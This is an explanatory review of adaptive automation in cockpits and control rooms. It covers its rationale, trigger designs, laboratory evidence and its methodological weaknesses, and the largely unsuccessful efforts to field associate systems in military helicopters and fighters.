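# Why adaptive automation has rarely moved from laboratory studies into deployed systems

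## What is adaptive automation, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Adaptive automation changes how much of a task it does while the task is under way. An ordinary autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude until the pilot switches it off, whereas an adaptive one would take over the altitude when the pilot had too much else to do and give it back when the workload eased. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have proposed such systems since the 1970s, mostly for cockpits and control rooms, where a few people monitor a complicated process. *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) described most of these systems as experimental rather than practical. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found few examples in nuclear plants.

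### The operator who only watches

A helicopter pilot might have to keep the aircraft at a set height, among other jobs. When flying by hand, the pilot constantly makes small corrections and learns from them how the aircraft responds, how rough the air is, and whether the controls feel right. With an altitude-hold system engaged, the pilot stops making these corrections. To maintain height, the pilot then only has to glance at the altimeter and step in if the system fails, which it rarely does.

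People are poor at monitoring automation. They lose situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. Over time they also lose the skill to do the work themselves, so they are slow to take over when they must. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a joint retrospective, Christopher Wickens attributed the loss of awareness to complacency, where operators rely on a system that has always worked, and to the "generation effect", where people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions a machine chose for them.

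O'Hara and Higgins treat the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 as a typical case. Airspeed sensors failed in cruise over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and a surprised crew had to fly by hand at high altitude. According to the accident report, they probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. All 228 people aboard died. Misleading cockpit messages also contributed, so the crash can't be attributed to the out-of-the-loop problem alone. But the US aviation regulator was concerned about fading manual skills and issued a safety alert on the subject in 2013.

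Monitoring the automation more closely does little to solve the problem. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quote an analysis of fighter cockpits by McDaniel. A pilot who monitors the automation continuously can intervene in about one second. A pilot busy with another task needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed and decide what to do, and in many situations the aircraft will not survive the delay. The pilot therefore has to keep watching, so the automation frees none of his attention.

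The laboratory evidence for all this was fairly thin when the Navy report appeared. Wickens and Kessel had found in 1981 that people who only watched a tracking task were slower to notice a sudden change in its behaviour than people who were also steering. In a helicopter simulation that resembled the example above, altitude hold improved performance and pilots reported low workload, but they responded more slowly to unexpected events in the hover. However, an experiment with a sorting task found that people caught errors better when the machine did the sorting, possibly because they had already seen the same errors in an earlier session. Another experiment found no effect on what people remembered from a cockpit display. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking tasks. Wickens later warned that more automation does not inevitably worsen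 people's response to failure, and suggested that good displays and training may protect against that effect. This matters for the case for adaptive automation because a better display is much simpler to build than an adaptive system.

### Why a fixed division of work fits badly

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks people do and which the machine does. Designers have traditionally made it once, at the design stage. The classic aid was a list, dating to Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people and machines each do better. In practice, designers often automated whatever the technology allowed and left the rest to people.

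An operator's workload, the mental demand of the current tasks relative to what the operator can handle, changes during a mission. The helicopter pilot has little to do on the way to the target area, but during the attack must handle radio calls, threat warnings and weapon settings at once. Keeping altitude hold on throughout would leave the pilot idle in transit and without practice, while never using it would overload the pilot during the attack. Some automation makes the imbalance worse. In the NASA memorandum *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, Prinzel (2003) uses Earl Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce workload when it is already low and add to it when it is high. His example is a co-pilot who must reprogram the flight computer for a new descent path when he should be looking out for other aircraft.

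Pilots also differ. A fixed scheme that suits the average pilot takes work away from a very good one who could have handled it.

Overload and idleness were largely problems in different kinds of aircraft, though. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that boredom was a complaint about automated airliners but might matter less in military aircraft, where the worry was overload. Adaptive automation was meant to address both.

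### How the loop works

O'Hara and Higgins define adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to changes in the situation. Such a system needs at least two configurations, each a defined division of tasks between operator and machine, and a trigger, the condition that makes it change from one to the other. In the helicopter, the pilot holds the altitude in the first configuration and the machine holds it in the second. Following the general scheme in Feigh and colleagues, and with invented numbers, the loop runs like this:

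1. Sensors and data feeds collect information: how far the helicopter has strayed from its assigned height, how many warnings are unanswered, which phase of the mission it is in, perhaps the pilot's heart rate.
2. Software turns these data into an estimate of the pilot's workload, say on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. It compares the estimate with an invocation threshold, the value at which the change happens. Say this is 70.
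4. When the estimate passes 70, altitude hold engages and a tone or a display tells the pilot so. The moment at which the task passes from one to the other is a transition.
5. The software goes on estimating. When the load has dropped, the altitude goes back to the pilot.

Feigh and colleagues point out that the last step had received the least attention, and it is awkward to design. Suppose the machine takes over altitude-keeping when the pilot's estimated load rises above 70 points and hands it back when the load falls below 70. Suppose also that altitude-keeping adds 15 points to the load. With 60 points of other work, the estimate is 75, so the machine takes over. The estimate then falls to 60, so the machine hands the task back, and the estimate returns to 75. Control would keep switching for as long as the other work stayed between 55 and 70 points. One standard engineering answer is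 to set a lower threshold for the return, say 50, and a minimum time in each configuration. Similarly, O'Hara and Higgins warn that a measure drifting back and forth across its threshold could switch the configuration every few seconds and badly distract the operator. But long spells of automatic control put the pilot back out of the loop.

According to Feigh and colleagues, an adaptive system can hand over a whole task, but it can also change when tasks are done, how it communicates with the user and what information it shows. An adaptive cockpit, for example, might leave altitude control with the pilot but hold back routine messages.

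### What can start a change

The simplest trigger is a command from the operator, as when a pilot presses a button to engage altitude hold. The system doesn't have to infer the pilot's state, but giving the command takes attention when the pilot has little to spare.

A critical event can also switch on the automation without the pilot's input. In the helicopter, the start of the attack run would engage altitude hold. The 1992 report gives the example of a "pop-up" weapon delivery, which would automate all the aircraft's defensive measures when it began. It also cites the Navy's AEGIS ship-defence system, in which the commander sets a small number of rules beforehand. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but the operator still presses the fire button. Such rules are easy to build and understand, but they don't take into account whether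 the individual pilot is overloaded at the time.

A trigger based on measured performance is tied more directly to the pilot. For example, the automation might take over if the helicopter strays more than 50 feet from its assigned height for ten seconds. Prinzel reports an objection from Mark Scerbo, another researcher in the field, that such a system is entirely reactive because it helps only after the pilot's performance has slipped.

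Physiological signals might give earlier warning of high workload. For example, altitude hold would engage when a pilot's heart rhythm or brain activity matched a profile recorded earlier, when that pilot's workload was high. Prinzel and others built laboratory systems that used scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity to regulate how engaged people were with a tracking task. These signals are attractive because they are continuous, whereas a supervisor may go minutes without touching a control. It is hard to say whether anyone can read them reliably in a working cockpit.

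Operator models predict the operator's state instead of measuring it. In 1978, Walden and Rouse modeled the pilot as a single server with a queue. Events in the aircraft's subsystems wait their turn, but a large enough flying error goes ahead of them. If such a model predicted that the events expected in the next two minutes would wait too long while the pilot also held the altitude, the machine could take over altitude control before anything went wrong. Other models try to infer what the pilot intends to do. All of these models are only as good as the theory behind them, and in combat an adversary works hard to make events unpredictable.

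Hybrid triggers combine these. The helicopter might engage altitude hold only if the attack run has begun *and* the pilot's height-keeping has started to deteriorate. Altitude hold would then stay off in transit, and also during an attack run if the pilot was coping.

### Adaptive or adaptable?

Many authors call automation adaptable if its share of the work changes only when the operator asks, and adaptive if the machine starts the change. Others, including Feigh and colleagues, use "adaptive" for both. O'Hara and Higgins do too, and consider this the more common usage. From here on, "adaptive" means that the machine starts the change, unless stated otherwise.

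The choice of definition affects how many systems count as adaptive. O'Hara and Higgins exclude the simple manual/automatic switch long used in nuclear plants, because operators do not typically use it in response to their own workload. Yet they include a General Electric reactor system in which operators select among three levels of automation. The two are hard to distinguish, and the narrower definition would largely exclude the General Electric system as well.

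The terminology reflects a disagreement about whether the person or the machine should start a change in automation. William Rouse, the engineer who did most to start the field, argued in a 1988 passage that Prinzel quotes that the aid would probably have to start the change, because the person who needs help is by definition too busy to arrange it. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that designers usually took nearly the opposite position, that the pilot acts as an executive and consents to each change unless a delay would be immediately disastrous. They recognized that giving consent adds a task for an overloaded pilot. Changes started by the machine avoid that effort but can surprise the pilot. Charles Billings and David Woods went further in a 1994 criticism, which Prinzel also quotes, and called self-adapting automation a potentially serious threat to the authority pilots need to be responsible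 for a flight's safety.

### From adaptive aiding to the Navy report

In their retrospective, Hancock and colleagues trace the idea of flexible automation to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The Navy report credits the adaptive version to Rouse (1976), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decision Making Responsibility between Supervisor and Computer*. Rouse was then at the University of Illinois, where NASA funded his group's work on automated decision making in the cockpit. One of the group's progress reports, Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976), *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, has a chapter on "adaptive computer aiding". A year later Rouse described a scheme for allocating tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. He recalled that pilots' comments on the idea in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule",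 but by 1987 he found them positive, if still conservative.

By the time of the 1992 report (the title page inside is dated 1990), researchers expected adaptive automation to keep workload and vigilance within bounds, maintain manual skills and keep the pilot involved in the task. Later authors added better situation awareness and quicker recovery when the automation fails. Most of these benefits follow from the helicopter example, in which the pilot flies by hand in the quiet stretches, which preserves skill and attention, and gets help when workload peaks. Better situation awareness is less obvious, because the machine holds the altitude during the peaks, so the pilot knows least about it just when the situation is most dangerous. Feigh and colleagues list the possible loss of awareness of whatever the automation has temporarily taken on as an open question.

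Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated adaptive automation in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and they described most of the available design guidance as "armchair" analysis and opinion. Their report laid the groundwork for a Navy programme, Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits, which went on to fund experiments on the idea.

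## What did the laboratory studies show?

The Navy programme and NASA paid for some of the first experiments on adaptive automation. Morrison (1993) collected the early results in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. At the Catholic University of America, Parasuraman and his co-workers had volunteers do three jobs at once in a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. The volunteers kept a drifting marker on target, switched pumps on and off to balance the fuel, and watched the engine readings for malfunctions. The experimenters could give any of these jobs to the computer.

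Later writers have drawn broad conclusions from this and similar work. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* says that adaptive automation improves performance and situation awareness, lowers workload and preserves skills, and it cites seven studies in support. Together, the three described below support much less than that.

### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh first measured how static automation, in which the computer's share of the work stays fixed, affects monitoring. Volunteers who were not pilots handled the tracking and fuel tasks by hand while the computer monitored the engines, and they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. They caught more than 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but only about 32% of those the computer missed when they served as its backup. The drop appeared after roughly 20 minutes.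 Eight experienced pilots did better in the same simulator but declined in the same way, from about 70% to about 55%.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a remedy for poor monitoring. All participants worked for three 30-minute sessions, each divided into three 10-minute blocks. In the control group, the computer handled the engines throughout. The "model-based" group took over the engines for the middle block of the second session and then returned them to the computer. This timing was based on a prediction, the same for everyone, that monitoring would have become poor by then. In the "performance-based" group, participants took over the engines at that point only if they had been missing too many failures.

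A paper in Morrison's collection reports results for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. Each of the three groups caught about 35% of the failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two adaptive groups caught about 62% on average, while the control group hardly improved. The gain shrank over the following blocks. In a longer follow-up, volunteers returned to controlling the engines manually twice, in blocks five and eight, and their detection rate stayed above its earlier level. Experienced pilots benefited from a manual block too.

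This is a large effect for such a simple intervention, but it is weak evidence for fitting the automation to the person. The performance-based rule returned the engines to anyone whose detection rate had fallen below 57%. Since the average was about 35%, most of that group must have qualified, so the two adaptive groups were probably treated almost identically. The model-based group got the engines back at a set time, so a timer that returned them every so often would presumably have worked as well, with no estimate of anyone's workload. The experiment also had no group that got something simpler, such as a reminder that the computer misses things.

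How often control switches between person and computer also seems to matter. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, 24 non-pilots alternated between ten-minute manual and automated periods, and their performance did not suffer when they returned to manual work. In another, the computer took over the tracking for two minutes at a time, and control switched between 3 and 10 times in a 20-minute session. Performance fell as the number of switches rose. That analysis was preliminary, and in half the sessions the volunteers chose when to switch, so people who were struggling may have switched more often. But Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) found a similar effect among people playing Tetris with an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Switching the aid on or off disrupted the players' mental rotation of the blocks.

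### Help when the work piles up

The Catholic University experiments dealt with inattention, while others dealt with overload. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an overload experiment by Hilburn and colleagues (1997), who tested military air traffic controllers using the Descent Advisor, a decision aid that worked out the best descent path for arriving aircraft. The aid was always on (the static condition), on only in light traffic, or on only when traffic density passed a threshold (the adaptive condition). The researchers estimated workload from the controllers' pupils and heart rate variability, and found significant benefits in the adaptive condition compared with the other two.

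The aid was on in both the adaptive and static conditions at the busiest moments, so the adaptive scheme's advantage presumably came from something else. Perhaps controllers who had just handled the light traffic by hand understood the traffic better when the rush began. In the light-traffic condition, the aid also switched on and off, but at the wrong times, and it helped less, which suggests that timing matters. The trigger was also simple, since traffic density comes from the radar picture and requires no measurement of the controller.

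Parasuraman and others tried a more personal trigger in an experiment on supervising unmanned vehicles. O'Hara and Higgins cite it from its 2009 publication, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo had already described it two years earlier. University students ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with four jobs:

- identify targets that appeared in the view from an unmanned aircraft
- send an unmanned ground vehicle around obstacles that blocked its route
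- answer radio messages, some of which tested their awareness of the situation
- watch a map, and press the space bar when a target they had already identified changed position

The researchers used the share of map changes each student detected as a running indicator of situation awareness, because people often overlook such changes when their attention is elsewhere. In the manual condition, students did everything themselves. In the static condition, target recognition software took over the identification task for everyone partway through the mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only for students who had detected fewer than 50% of the map changes. The researchers ran each condition with an easier and a harder version of the radio task.

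Before the software came on, the conditions did not differ. Once it was on, students noticed the most map changes with adaptive automation, fewer with static automation and the fewest with none. According to O'Hara and Higgins, workload ratings were highest in the manual condition, lower with static automation and lowest with adaptive automation. Awareness scores were better with automation than without it, but did not differ significantly between static and adaptive automation.

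Kaber and Endsley's experiment, which most authors date to 2004 and O'Hara and Higgins to 2003, separated the effects of how much the automation does from the effects of passing control back and forth, which other studies tend to mix. Students tracked and eliminated moving targets while also doing a secondary monitoring task. The automation worked at a low, intermediate or high level, and control alternated between student and machine on a preset schedule. For comparison, students also did the task entirely by hand or left it to full automation. Students' awareness and their performance on the main task depended mostly on the level of automation. Low levels gave the best performance and intermediate levels the best awareness. Alternating control affected workload and performance on the secondary task. For a designer, this suggests choosing the right fixed level before asking whether it should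 vary.

### The comparison problem

Shaw and colleagues (2010) had students control three simulated unmanned aircraft, using unarmed ones to find hostile targets for an armed one to attack. In one condition, the students did everything by hand. In another, they could choose between manual control and partial automation, which ran scripts such as a targeting sequence. In the last, they could also choose full autonomy, though they still approved each weapon launch. The more options the students had, the more targets they tracked. Shaw and colleagues took this as support for adaptive automation, although strictly the automation was adaptable, since the students made the changes.

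O'Hara and Higgins object that the design cannot show this. Both flexible conditions included automation and the manual one did not, so the students may have done better simply because a machine was helping them. No group used the same automation in a fixed form.

In a hypothetical example, helicopter pilots stay close to their assigned height for 60% of a mission when flying by hand, 80% with adaptive altitude hold, and 85% with static altitude hold, which is always on. A study that compared only the adaptive and manual conditions would find a gain of 20 points, but the adaptive condition is 5 points worse than the static one. Adaptive altitude hold might still be the better choice if it preserved the pilot's skill or awareness, but the study would have to measure those.

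A static condition doesn't settle everything either. In the same example, altitude hold might be on for the whole mission in the static condition and for 40% of it in the adaptive one. The two conditions then differ both in how much automation the pilot gets and in when it arrives. To separate these, researchers can add a "yoked" group. Each pilot in it has a partner in the adaptive group, and altitude hold switches on and off exactly when it did for the partner, whatever the yoked pilot's own workload. The amount of automation and the number of transitions are then the same. With all four groups, each comparison answers a different question:

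- **adaptive against manual:** does some automation beat none?
- **adaptive against static:** is it better to vary the automation than to leave it on?
- **adaptive against yoked:** does it help to time the changes to the individual?

If both pilots fly the same mission, the attack overloads them at the same moment, so the partner's schedule will suit the yoked pilot fairly well. Comparison with a yoked group therefore measures only how much the system gains by following the individual rather than the mission. To test whether timing matters at all, researchers need another group that gets the same amount of help at random moments.

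Sebok and colleagues (2003) used brain recordings to trigger automation in a tracking task. The adaptive group tracked better and reported lower workload than both a yoked group and a group that got help at random. Of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review, this one probably provides the cleanest evidence that the timing of help matters.

Most of the other studies isolate the effect of adaptation less well. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki (2014) compared no help with three strengths of collision avoidance, from a warning to taking over the steering, and had no static condition. Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) did have one, but their adaptive system warned drivers who drifted out of lane, while the static one only displayed the car's position. An alert may attract attention better than a display, whether or not it adapts. *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller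 decision making* describes a system that steps in when the controller's decisions are poor, before workload rises. The system improved efficiency and safety "as compared to manual control".

The unmanned-vehicle experiment did much better, with all three basic conditions, but it didn't match the amount of automation between them. Every student in the static condition got the target software, while in the adaptive condition only those who scored below 50% did. The adaptive group therefore received less automation overall, unless every student in it scored below 50%. Its advantage in spotting map changes could mean that the software helped most where people needed it. It could also mean that students who were coping did better without the software, in which case less automation for everybody might have worked as well. Giving the software to the same number of students regardless of their scores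 would have distinguished between these explanations.

### Performance, awareness and workload

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, with exceptions that the research does not explain. The exceptions are clearest in experiments that included static automation.

Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011) had people supervise several unmanned aircraft while software combined their results on different tasks into one score. Automation increased when the score fell below one threshold and decreased when it rose above another. Participants analysed images better with this adaptive automation than with static automation. Their results on other tasks were also better, but not all the differences were statistically significant. In a follow-up in 2012, participants were both faster and more accurate with the adaptive version. They also rated their awareness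 higher and their workload lower, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) found a more complicated pattern among students who ran reconnaissance with an unmanned ground vehicle. In the adaptive condition, the number of targets on the display triggered changes in automation. When that number rose, students' threat detection suffered less in the adaptive condition than in the static one, but it also held up in the manual condition. When the number fell, students performed best in the adaptive condition. Neither their workload nor their ability to notice changes on the map differed between conditions. Cosenzo and colleagues suspected that even the easy version of the task had been demanding. In a follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), more automation helped regardless of load, but switching between levels hurt performance under high load,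 which is when an adaptive system is supposed to switch.

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) found no difference in how well students detected targets, but the students reported better awareness, more confidence, lower workload and slightly more trust when the automation came on only under heavy load.

This may be partly because the automation didn't always help with what made the task hard. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2013), students drove an unmanned vehicle while looking for threats and for changes on a map. When the automation supported the kind of thinking the task demanded, the adaptive version worked better than the static one. When it supported something else, it helped much less and sometimes added to the workload. Kaber and colleagues (2005) found that adaptive help in simulated air traffic control worked better for gathering information and carrying out actions than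 for analysis and decisions. One result from each study is too little to establish a rule, but designers would want to know which tasks are worth automating before deciding when to automate them.

The findings on situation awareness are hard to combine. Some studies found that adaptive automation improved it compared with static automation, others did not, and many did not specify what they had measured. Awareness of the overall situation differs from awareness of what the automation is doing, and adaptive automation could easily improve one while harming the other.

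O'Hara and Higgins write that adaptive automation is likely to reduce workload compared with manual work and raise it compared with static automation. The second claim seems inconsistent with the experiments they describe. Workload was lower with adaptive than with static automation in the unmanned-vehicle experiment, in Calhoun's 2011 study and in de Visser and Parasuraman's study. Their reasoning is still plausible, since an operator has to notice each change and work out what it means. Perhaps this took little effort in these experiments because the tasks were short and simple.

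### Catching failures

This research started with the out-of-the-loop problem, which is mainly about what happens when the automation fails, but the evidence is thinnest on such failures. Wickens and colleagues pooled studies of automation failure (18 in the version that Onnasch, Wickens and others published in 2014). They found that the more the automation does, and the further it goes beyond gathering information into deciding and acting, the better the human and automation perform together while everything works and the worse they perform when the automation fails.

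One response is to keep automation at a moderate level permanently. Adaptive automation is another, at least in principle, because the operator still does the task by hand between the peaks. O'Hara and Higgins suggest this and say the research tentatively supports it, but the only experiment they found that specifically tests it is the one by Parasuraman and colleagues on the ten minutes of manual monitoring. O'Hara and Higgins also exclude schedules fixed in advance from their definition of adaptive automation, because nothing about the operator or the plant triggers the change. Their definition therefore rules out half of that test, the model-based group.

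It also tested only whether the volunteers noticed an engine malfunction that the computer had overlooked. They did not have to work out why the automation had failed or take over a task it had been doing, as the crew of Air France 447 did. A more relevant test would make the automation fail at peak workload, when an adaptive system has taken on the most tasks and the operator has the least attention to spare. Shaw and colleagues did present their students with an unexpected event that the automation could not handle. The time they took to deal with it did not differ significantly between manual control and either flexible condition.

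### From the laboratory to the job

Most participants in these experiments were students with little training, working at desktop simulations with few tasks and simple displays. O'Hara and Higgins contrast this with a nuclear control room, where a trained crew is supported by maintenance and engineering staff. They point out that professionals and novices think differently about tasks and decisions, and want the findings confirmed with professionals in real settings. The pilots in the Catholic University experiments and the controllers in Hilburn's are therefore valuable even though there were few of them. Still, the pilots' monitoring declined much less than the non-pilots', so a remedy that works well for students may help professionals less.

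Duration is a bigger difference, I would argue, than it looks from the published effect sizes.

The longest of the Catholic University experiments lasted two hours. That is too short to test claims about preserving skills, which concern pilots and operators who work with the same automation for months or years. It is also too short to show whether people get used to the transitions, or learn to anticipate them and change how they work.

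Failures were also far more common in the experiment than on the job. The researchers plotted a detection rate for every ten-minute block, so the computer must have failed in every block. Real operators may go for years without seeing a particular failure. Ten minutes of manual practice raised detection for the next half hour or so among people who had reason to expect failures. It is an open question whether the practice would help someone who has never seen the system fail.

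Newer experiments have measured operators' reactions as well as their performance. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) used a simplified air traffic control task in which support came on when the controller's decisions were poor. More frequent support increased frustration, lowered acceptance and did not improve workload ratings. Efficiency measures alone would not show this, and it matters because controllers who dislike a system can often find ways not to use it.

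Recent military and civil work has shifted towards how handoffs should happen. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) reviewed research from 2013 to 2023 for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. They stress that pilots must keep their situation awareness during handoffs and be able to see what the system is doing and will do next. Part of their advice on handoffs comes from Kaber and Endsley's 2004 paper, so recommendations for military aircraft still draw on experiments on students. A later report from the same laboratory, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), examines how transparency and handoffs affect workload, awareness and trust. In a 2026 paper on air traffic control, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe CODA, an adaptive digital assistant meant to absorb changes in demand while keeping controllers engaged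 and in charge.

Some of the doubts about using adaptive automation in practice come from the people who ran the successful experiments. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo noted that triggers based on performance had worked in simulations but might be impractical on real missions, because establishing that someone is doing badly can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. Measuring performance might also mean giving a busy soldier one more task. They hoped to avoid adding a task by scoring one that soldiers already do, such as answering the radio.

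## What became of the attempts to build it in aviation, process control and medicine?

O'Hara and Higgins concluded in 2020 that there had been "few actual [adaptive automation] systems fielded". Researchers therefore had little evidence of how real operators use them.

Even that count is generous, because it includes systems that operators switch themselves. O'Hara and Higgins describe all the nuclear systems they review as operator-commanded. Counting only systems in which the machine starts the change would exclude most of that list.

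Feigh and colleagues wrote in 2012 that better sensors had allowed researchers to build, field and test a new generation of systems that respond to the user's mental state. The work they cite includes Prinzel's laboratory experiments, so "field" here can include trying a system out with a few volunteers and doesn't necessarily mean that people relied on it in their daily work.

None of the systems described below clearly qualifies as fielded adaptive automation, if that means a system in routine operational use that itself adjusts the automation in response to the operator's state. The closest is a decision aid in the US Army's newest attack helicopters, but public accounts of it don't give enough detail to tell whether it qualifies.

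### The Pilot's Associate

Most of the money spent on these attempts went into military aviation. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) counts more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries and conservatively estimates their total cost at $240 million. These programmes developed associate systems, which infer what the crew is trying to do and adapt the displays and the automation to it. Two American programmes, the Pilot's Associate and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, account for about two thirds of that total.

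The Pilot's Associate was for single-seat fighters, whose pilots have nobody to share the work with. It began in the mid-1980s with parallel awards of about $40 million each to Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. The Air Force wanted to know whether intelligent software could make fighters built after 1995 more effective and more likely to survive. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also wanted a demonstration for its Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme to advance artificial intelligence, and that aim could be met even if no pilot ever flew with the software.

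The system had five cooperating parts. Two assessed the situation, two made plans, and one managed the pilot's displays and controls. The software deduced the pilot's intentions from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. For example, if a missile warning sounded as a fighter flew towards its target and the pilot broke off sharply, the software would conclude that the pilot had switched from attacking to evading. It could then bring the threat display forward and propose an escape route. Developers discussed adding physiological sensors but mostly left them out, partly because the technology wasn't ready.

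Associate systems could also act on the aircraft itself, including its sensors, communications and even weapons, if the pilot allowed it. Pilots usually gave this permission on the ground before the mission. Because the machine started the changes but made only those the pilot had approved in advance, such a system is hard to classify as strictly adaptive or strictly adaptable.

By 1991 both teams had demonstrated a full mission in simulation. Miller and Dorneich do not describe any flight tests of the Pilot's Associate, or say why the programme went no further.

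They do write that associate technologies "are being incorporated into the F-22 Raptor", the Air Force fighter that entered service in 2005. If true, this would be the most important case of adoption in the record. But their only source is a 2004 web page of the ISX Corporation, apparently the company's own description of its work on the Pilot's Associate. The claim is plausible, since Lockheed held one of the two awards and led the development of the F-22, but it is vague. "Technologies" could mean software that merges data from several sensors, which is useful in any fighter and need not adapt to the pilot. Without a description of what went into the aircraft, the F-22 does not count as a fielded associate.

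### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The Army's version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, went further. It was for attack and scout helicopters with a crew of two, cost nearly $80 million, and for much of its duration was the Army's largest research and development programme. McDonnell Douglas won the contract and soon afterwards merged with Boeing, which finished the work in 1999.

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* divides the system into two parts. The first was a package of advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment, in which each piece did a single job without taking into account what the crew wanted. The second, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, used explicit models of the crew's tasks to coordinate this equipment.

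A crew needs to know what such software has concluded about them. Two of the designers, Miller and Funk, watched helicopter crews and found that they spent about a third of their time coordinating their work by talking about things like who was doing what and what came next. They therefore added a small display that showed the general mission context the software had inferred, the most important task for the pilot and for the copilot, and the task the software was working on. The crew could correct any of these, so a pilot could in effect tell the system that he did not intend to attack and that it should stop helping him do so.

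O'Hara and Higgins report a test of this in a high-fidelity simulator. Four crews flew realistic scenarios, half of them with the display and half without. The eight pilots found the display useful and rated their workload lower with the system, but did not rate their performance higher. The study was small and relied on the pilots' own ratings. O'Hara and Higgins also do not make clear whether the flights without the display still had the rest of the associate, so the result might concern the display more than the adaptation.

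According to Boeing (1999), a prototype Apache Longbow helicopter first flew with the system in October 1998 and had logged more than 90 flight hours by the following July, with about 50 more to come. Lopez, reporting for *Flight International* after the contract ended, counted more than 91 sorties, and Miller and Dorneich mention over 90 flight tests. The software therefore ran in a real helicopter under fairly realistic conditions, but none of the three accounts reports how well crews did with it or compares them with crews who flew without it. Boeing said that the technology needed further tests before fielding.

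For a while the Army seemed set to buy the associate. Its programme manager, George Dimitrov, told Lopez that the Apache office had "embraced" it and planned to fit it in the 218 helicopters to be rebuilt from 2007 under a third multi-year contract. The Army had not decided whether to add it to the roughly 530 Apaches in the first two batches. It was also considering the associate for the new Comanche scout helicopter and for a command version of the Black Hawk. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported that the results would also be used in an unmanned combat aircraft that Boeing was developing.

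Two of these aircraft programs ended for reasons specific to them. The Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, and Boeing's unmanned aircraft never went into production. The Apache is the more telling case because it did go into service. In a July 2014 notice, reposted by SAM Daily (2014), the Apache office asked industry for "existing" decision aids that it might use in the newest model, the AH-64E. Aviation Week's *US Army Looks Cockpit Decision Aiding AH-64E* pointed out that the Army had flight-tested the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate 15 years earlier. The Army would hardly have needed to ask if its Apaches already had the system. None of these accounts explains the gap between the flight tests and the 2014 request.

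### A decision aid in service

The Army did eventually field a decision aid in Version 6 of the AH-64E, which reached its first units in January 2021. The U.S. Army's *PEO Aviation team trains pilots and maintainers on new Apache aircraft* calls it "the first cognitive decision aiding system", and the core of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had the same name. The War Zone's *Here's the Army's Plan for Making Its Apaches More Capable at Sea* traces the Army's interest back to the first requirements for this generation of Apache, so the idea probably survived even though the 2007 plan did not. The shared name doesn't establish whether any of the original software survived too.

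It is hard to establish what the new system does. The War Zone, working from a basic description, thought it sounded like software that automates parts of targeting, rejects false sensor tracks and perhaps suggests routes of attack. Lockheed Martin's *Flying with V6 Apache* quotes the commander of the first battalion to receive Version 6, who expected the system to help crews in "maneuvering to the target". These descriptions fit an associate that does more as the crew gets busier, but they fit equally well a decision aid that works the same way regardless of the crew's workload.

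The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) compared Version 6 with the older Version 4 in mock battles in 2019. DOT&E's *AH-64E* reports that pilots found Version 6 easier to use and said it reduced their workload, and that its units scored higher on mission success. But Version 6 also had a longer-ranged daytime sight, a better radar and a new device for locating enemy radars. The test office credits these sensors with the most striking result, a rate of finding and engaging threat radars 4.5 times higher than before. It gives no separate result for the decision aid. The laboratory studies had the same comparison problem, but here a dozen things changed at once.

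The Army did not regard the problem of overload as solved either. According to FlightGlobal's *US Army studies data fusion for FARA and FLRAA*, the Army asked manufacturers for ideas on overloaded pilots in its next generation of helicopters, ahead of a development programme planned for fiscal year 2021. This was about two decades after the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate flew as an answer to the same problem.

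Miller and Dorneich come closest to explaining why associates had such a hard time. Miller had spent 17 years on these systems and had taken part in most of the programmes, so the two are well informed, though hardly neutral. They offer the following as personal opinion:

- Pilots were often unwilling to use an associate in realistic settings unless they could control it or at least override it.
- Teams in different companies tended to build their parts separately and leave the integration to the end, which rarely worked.
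- The user interface typically got 5% or less of the effort, although every fault elsewhere in the system reached the pilot through it.
- Few programmes had the money to build software that learned the habits of individual pilots.

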